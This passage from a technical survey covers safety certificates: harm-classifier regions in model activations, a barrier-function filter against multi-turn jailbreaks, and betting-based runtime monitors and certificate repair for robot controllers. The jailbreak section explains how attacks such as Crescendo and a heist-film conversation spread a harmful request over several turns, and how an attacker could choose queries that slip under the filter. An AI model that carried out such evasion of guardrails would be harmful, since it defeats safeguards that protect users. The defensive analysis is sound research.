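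The box also misses many harmful messages. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 messages and tested them on 100 others. The single box contained 83 percent of the new harmful messages for GPT-2 but only 23 percent for Llama. They conclude that Llama's representations of harm are widely spread, but much of the difference may come from the number of coordinates. A new message falls outside the range of the previous 9,900 in a given coordinate with probability 2/9,901. If the coordinates are independent, the probability that it lies inside the box is 86 percent with 768 coordinates, the number in the smallest GPT-2, and 44 percent with 4,096. Even if a box passed the test, the result would not cover most new harmful messages to Llama, or kinds of harm other than toxicity.

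Kezins and colleagues also tried a softer description of the harmful region, a *Gaussian mixture*, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds. If x follows one such cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sum inside σ follows an ordinary bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The probability that the score exceeds τ is then

1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1−τ)) − w·μ − b)/√(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging over the clouds gives the share of the modelled harm that the classifier catches. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. At the lower threshold, it rose to 98 percent for GPT-2 and 100 percent for BERT. Llama's two thresholds were the same.

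Kezins and colleagues call these figures probabilistic certificates, but they are exact only for the fitted normal distributions, and there is no bound on the error of the fit. At the balanced threshold, Llama caught all 100 harmful test messages, BERT caught 86 and GPT-2 caught 85. The calculated share is far too low for BERT and perhaps slightly too high for GPT-2, so it is not a lower limit on the real detection rate. Counting detections in a large random sample of harmful messages would give such a limit without assuming normal distributions.

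### Conversation as a dynamical system

A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a language model answer a request that it should refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the request over several messages. One example begins with questions about heist films, moves on to how the characters plan and escape, and ends with a request for a complete plan. A classifier that reads each message alone may flag nothing until the last one. A conversation has dynamics because each answer depends on what came before, unlike a stream of unrelated photographs.

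Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, model these dynamics with small neural networks. An existing language network turns each query and each answer into a vector of 768 numbers. A trained function f then updates the state of the conversation from the previous state and the new query:

x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k)).

A second function predicts the answer's vector from x(k) and u(k), and training adjusts both functions until the predictions fit recorded conversations. A third network, h(x(k−1), u(k)), predicts whether answering the query would be harmful. Its training labels are GPT-4o's ratings of recorded answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as unsafe. The value of h is the predicted probability of an unsafe rating minus that of the most likely safe rating. A filter blocks the query if h + m ≥ 0, where m is a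 safety margin, and otherwise passes it to the language model.

The barrier function φ(x) is the highest value of h(x, u) + m over all queries u that an attacker could reasonably send next. The paper's theorem requires φ to be negative at the current state and to stay negative after every such query. If this holds at every turn, the language model never gives a harmful answer. The certificate is deterministic, with the attacker's query as the disturbance, and it involves no expectation or bound of the form η + cT.

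The learned dynamics come with no proof of safety. The theorem treats f as an exact description of the conversation and the predictions of h as the true labels, but both come from training, and Hu and colleagues prove no bound on the error of either. They also assume that the same query always leads to the same answer vector, although a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Computing φ requires a list of every reasonable query, which nobody can produce. A corollary avoids this by assuming that the attacks in the data already use the worst possible queries.

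When running, the filter evaluates h, not φ, for each incoming query and passes the query only if h + m < 0. Whether the answer is harmless depends on whether h is correct, as with any other guardrail classifier, but this method adds a memory of the conversation.

This memory is useful in practice. Hu and colleagues trained the networks on attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo and tested the filter on other language models, using 200 harmful goals and normally at most eight queries per attack. In December 2025 they added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were then among the newest models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with the filter.

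| Language model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 |

All three attack methods also appeared in the training data. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of training, the filter still reduced those attacks' success rates against Llama-3-8B from about 40 percent to 17.5 and 15 percent. Some of the effect therefore carries over to attacks the networks were not trained on.

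The margin that gave the strongest results, 0.001, also lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 87 to 63 percent, because the filter blocked many harmless questions and each blocked question counted as wrong. With no margin, the score fell only to 85 percent, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5 percent of the time and Opposite-day 64.5 percent. Such a small margin matters because h is often very close to zero. In the heist conversation, the final harmful request had a value of 0.0002, and two of the harmless questions before it had values of about −0.001. Hu and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.0005 as a compromise.

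Their test of an attacker who knows about the filter is weak. The attacker generated three versions of each query and sent the one with the highest value of h, which the filter is most likely to block. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo with the filter only rose from 43 to 43.5 percent. An attacker trying to get past the filter would choose the version with the lowest value, and the experiment does not show how often that would work.

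*TRACE* (2026), which presents a rival defence that reasons about the whole conversation, uses the filter as a baseline and calls it the closest published defence of this kind with released code. *BarrierSteer* (2026) also uses a barrier function, but it steers a language model towards a learned safe set instead of blocking queries. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises the wording of a prompt, from 47.5 percent to zero, and that of AutoDAN from 27.5 to about 5 percent. Stronger steering generally resists more attacks, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests or answer them worse. Because the safe set is learned, keeping the model inside it prevents harm only as far as the set matches what people would call harmless.

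## Checking a learned certificate while the system runs

An analyst computes a certificate before the system goes into use, so the proof covers the system only as modelled, and the certificate does not show whether the system has since changed. For the worked example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the certificate B(x) = x²/4 bounds the probability of failure within 20 steps by 0.1125. If the steering later fails completely, so that the factor 0.9 becomes 1, the drift condition still holds with the same c = 0.0025. But if the standard deviation of the gusts doubles to 0.2, B can rise by 0.01 per step on average, and the same function gives a weaker bound of 0.2625.

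A learned certificate can also be wrong from the start, because training checks the conditions only at sampled states. The problem is worse when the data come from a machine in operation, because it can't be returned to the same state hundreds of times and each sampled state has only one recorded next state. The training loss is then the same whether B rose because of a real upward drift or because of one random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, from October 2026, trains certificates on such data without proving that they are valid, and tests them while the system runs. The test requires the observed states and the function B, but no model of the dynamics or the noise.

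### Betting against the drift condition

The null hypothesis is that the drift condition holds with c = 0, which means that, given everything observed so far, the expected next value of B is no higher than the present one. A single step cannot refute this. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and sometimes slips back by one step. Its certificate is valid as long as it slips on at most a quarter of its steps, so it takes a long series of slips, rather than one, to give evidence of a fault.

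The monitor gathers evidence by betting imaginary money. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every step that B will rise. If δ is the change in B and λ is the stake, which the monitor must choose before it observes δ, the step multiplies the capital by

1 + λδ.

If the null hypothesis is true, δ is at most zero on average, so the capital cannot grow on average under any choice of stakes. The capital is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1. If it also stays nonnegative, then by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/q is at most q. The monitor sounds an alarm when the capital reaches 1/q, so q is the false-alarm level. For q = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

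Capping the stake λ at 1/B(x(t)) keeps the capital nonnegative. B cannot fall below zero, so it can fall by at most its present value B(x(t)) in one step, and under the cap the factor 1 + λδ cannot be negative. With B = 0.04 and a stake of 40, a fall to zero would give a factor of −0.6, which would make the capital negative and invalidate the inequality.

Below the cap, the monitor sets its stake from recent experience. It keeps two running sums, which fade by 8 percent per step:

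- S(t) = 0.92·S(t−1) + δ(t),
- Q(t) = 0.92·Q(t−1) + δ(t)².

The stake for the next step is S/Q, or zero if S is negative. For small bets, this is roughly the stake that would have made the capital grow fastest over the recent changes. Without the fading, S would equal B(x(t)) − B(x(0)), and a long fall early in the run would hide a later rise. The experiments cap the stake at 100.

The following sequence of B values shows the calculation for q = 0.05.

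| Step | B | Change δ | Stake λ | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | | | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.08 | +0.05 | 30.5 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| 5 | 0.20 | +0.12 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 9.47 |
| 6 | 0.45 | +0.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 21.3 |

The first stake is zero because there are no earlier observations to base it on. The stake equals the cap 1/B at steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, and S/Q = 0.01686/0.000553 = 30.5 at step 4. The capital passes 20 at step 6, while the system is still safe.

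A simpler monitor would always stake 1/B, so its capital would equal B(x(t))/B(x(0)). It would have sounded the alarm one step earlier in this example, but it also bets while B is falling. If B first fell from 0.10 to 0.01, the simple monitor would lose nine tenths of its capital and could not sound an alarm until B reached 2. The adaptive monitor stops betting when recent changes in B are mostly negative.

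The starting value of B limits what any such monitor can detect. While B rises without interruption, the capital grows by at most the same factor. A run that climbs straight from B = 0.1 to B = 1 therefore reaches the unsafe set with a capital of at most 10, which is too little to raise an alarm at q = 0.05. A different stake would not help, because a valid certificate with η = 0.1 allows up to one run in ten to fail, so a single failure is not evidence against it at the 5 percent level.

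If a certificate allows a rise of c per step, the monitor can subtract c from every change and lower the cap to 1/(B + c). Giacobbe and colleagues prove the false-alarm guarantee for such certificates and for systems in continuous time.

### The price of an earlier alarm

The alarm limit need not be the same at every step. With a horizon of T steps and a patience factor g, the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* sounds an alarm when the capital reaches

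g^(T−t)/q.

If g is above 1, the limit starts high and falls to 1/q at the horizon. In the experiments with q = 0.05 and T = 400, the limit for the setting with g above 1 falls from about 1,090 to 20, so a brief wobble after a drone's take-off is unlikely to cause an alarm. For the setting with g below 1, the limit rises from about 7.4 to 20.

Keeping the limit at 1/q delays detection but keeps the false-alarm probability within q. Lowering the limit over time weakens the guarantee to q/g^(T−1), which is 13.6 percent here instead of 5 percent. Any limit fixed in advance that drops below 1/q weakens the guarantee in a similar way. For example, if the limit is 10 at some step, the capital could stay at 1 until then and jump to 10 with probability 1/10 or fall to 0 otherwise. This is a fair game, and it produces a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

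The guarantee also covers only one run, because the monitor restarts with a capital of 1 each time. With a valid certificate and q = 0.05, 100 runs could produce about five false alarms. An operator can keep the probability of any false alarm across those runs to at most 5 percent by dividing q by 100, but this raises the limit from 20 to 2,000.

### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments used a million simulated runs of each benchmark, 1,000 from each of 1,000 starting states, with q = 0.05 and a horizon of 400 steps. The first benchmark has one variable and the valid certificate x². From the starting state with the most false alarms, 0.9 percent of runs raised a false alarm under the constant limit, 0.1 percent under the patient limit and 3.5 percent under the impatient limit, all well within the guarantees. The second benchmark, the Van der Pol oscillator with a valid polynomial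 certificate of degree ten, produced no alarms.

To simulate a changed environment, the researchers then added a random push to the oscillator from step 100 onwards. At the state (−0.07, 0.30), the expected next value of B rose to 0.2032, above the current value of 0.1986, so the old certificate was no longer valid. The third benchmark has a neural controller and a neural certificate that was invalid from the start. Under the patient limit, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for about 80 percent of the starting states on the disturbed oscillator and 78 percent on the third benchmark. For the simple monitor that always stakes 1/B, the corresponding shares of starting states were 18 and 24 percent.

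An alarm can also trigger an intervention. The table shows what happened when an alarm ended the run, together with the results for a robot arm.

| System | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without a stop | Unsafe with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with added push | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural controller | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% |

For the neural controller, the alarm came early enough to prevent about half of the unsafe runs, assuming that a stopped system stays safe. That condition is easy to arrange in a simulation.

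### A robot arm with injected faults

The largest test used π₀.₅, a *vision-language-action policy* (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion commands for a robot). In simulation, it controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. For each task, the researchers trained a certificate on 20 runs without faults and 120 constructed unsafe states. The certificate took 134 physical quantities as input, such as joint angles and object positions, instead of camera images.

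They then injected six faults. Four rotated the arm's commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and one of these also ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They tested each combination of task and fault from ten starting states, for a total of 180 runs. The monitor used the impatient limit with q = 0.1, and an alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

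The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left the box from 83 of 180 to 19. In one run with the wine bottle and commands rotated by 180 degrees, the monitor raised its alarm at step 154, 2.6 seconds before the unprotected arm left the box at step 206. Most of the remaining failures happened too fast for the monitor to prevent. Under some faults the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the capital had grown enough to trigger the alarm. The number of unsafe runs depended heavily on the choice of limit, rising to 40 with the constant limit and 65 with the patient one.

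None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, but with 95 percent confidence this shows only that the rate of false alarms is below about 10 percent. The guarantee is weaker, since the impatient limit allows false alarms in up to 27 percent of runs even if the certificate is valid.

Evaluating B and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, almost all of it spent evaluating B. The arm receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so this delay is negligible. A real robot would also have to measure the 134 quantities, which the simulator supplies without error.

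### Alarms, silence and the need for a fallback

An alarm is evidence that the drift condition does not hold, but it does not predict harm. On the disturbed oscillator, almost half of the runs raised an alarm and none left the safe set. The robot arm also stayed in its box in all 30 runs under the 10-newton force, but 15 of them raised an alarm, and stopping those 15 reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10. An alarm at q = 0.05 also does not mean that the certificate is invalid with probability 95 percent, because q, like ζ in PROSAC, is a property of the test.

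The absence of an alarm is even harder to interpret, because the system may never visit the states where the condition fails, or the violation may be too small to distinguish from noise. In the hill example, if the robot slips on half of its steps, the monitor's capital grows by a factor of 20 in about 22 steps with the best constant stake. If the robot slips on 30 percent of its steps, slightly more than the permitted 25 percent, the same growth takes about 470 steps.

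Giacobbe and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They divide each change in B, after subtracting the permitted rise, by the largest possible fall, which gives a score of at least −1. If the expected score is at least s at every step and no score exceeds 1, a monitor that stakes s/2 sounds an alarm within N steps with probability at least 1−m, provided that

N ≥ (8/s²)·ln(1/(q·r·m)),

where r is the capital available for this bet when the violation begins. With q = m = 0.05 and r = 1, this is about 4,800 steps for s = 0.1 and 480,000 for s = 0.01.

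In experiments where a linear controller's input was 5 percent too weak, the drift condition failed at every step, yet each of three betting strategies raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. With the input 20 percent too weak, all three detected the failure in every run. Basing the stake on earlier visits to nearby states helps when the condition fails only in some regions. In a model of a heated building with an 8 percent heating loss, this strategy detected the failure in all 50 runs, while the other two detected it in none. On 16 neural controllers under changed dynamics, the same strategy raised an alarm in 43 percent of runs and the others in about 11 percent. The exact drift is unknown for these controllers, so the condition may have held in some of the runs without an alarm.

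The monitor only detects when the certificate should no longer be trusted, so the operator needs a safe fallback before the first alarm. A robot arm on a bench can lock its joints, but a drone in the air or a car on a motorway cannot simply stop. The fallback must also work from the states in which alarms occur and under the fault that caused them. For example, if a fault reverses all motor commands, a backup controller that uses the same motors will also steer the wrong way, but a brake will still work.

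### Repairing the certificate

Stopping protects the machine, but with the stop, the faulty arm completed only 10 of 180 tasks. The researchers therefore used a few recorded runs to estimate how the arm now responded to commands, and corrected the policy's output accordingly. The arm then completed 101 tasks and left the box once. They offer no proof for the corrected system.

An earlier method has the same limitation. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) monitored a neural controller and its certificate in systems without noise, where two successive states are enough to estimate whether B is changing as it should. They collected the states at which a condition failed and retrained both networks on them. For a drone flying among 1,024 others, this raised the share of time without a collision from 94.0 to 99.1 percent, compared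 with 96.6 percent when they retrained only on states from actual collisions. Yu and colleagues stress that the repaired controller has no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the original.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (November 2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues do prove their repairs correct, but for a different problem. Their system has known, noise-free dynamics and a valid certificate, and then a new obstacle appears. The certificates are deterministic, like those in the first section, but apply to systems that move in steps. From every safe state, the next value of B must be at most a fixed fraction of its current value.

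The method draws a box around the obstacle, by default five times as wide in every direction, and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it tries three repairs in turn:

1. Keep the controller and all but the last layer of the certificate network. B is linear in the weights of its last layer, so a linear program can look for new ones. It imposes the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin based on Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between.
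2. If no weights work, adjust the controller as well, using the remaining violation as the training loss.
3. If that also fails, retrain both networks for the box alone.

The last check covers steps into and out of the box, where one certificate replaces the other. B must satisfy its condition on these steps too, or the system could enter the box with a value that the local certificate does not allow.

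Lv and colleagues tested four control problems with five new obstacles each, and all 20 repairs succeeded. The repair for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 15 minutes. Later repairs started from the previous one, and all but one needed only the linear program, taking between 11 and 86 seconds. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within two hours in only 3 of the 20 cases. In those three, the repair was 3.5 to 26 times faster, or 17.3 times on average. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2 percent lower than before. The results also depended on the size of the box, since every repair failed at 60 percent of the default margin and the linear program alone was never enough at 140 percent.

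The proof assumes that the Lipschitz constants are correct, that the perception system detects the whole obstacle, and that the system cannot jump directly from one repaired box into another. The system also needs somewhere safe to wait during a repair, which may take 15 minutes.

An engineer cannot apply this repair directly when the betting monitor sounds an alarm, because the repair relies on an exact model and handles only a new unsafe region. An alarm suggests that the dynamics or the noise differ from the model, so the engineer would first have to identify the new dynamics and bound the remaining error. The linear program could in principle handle noise, because the expected next value of B is also linear in the last layer's weights. It would then need guaranteed bounds on those expectations, and the check at the border would have to cover every gust that could carry the system into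 the box.
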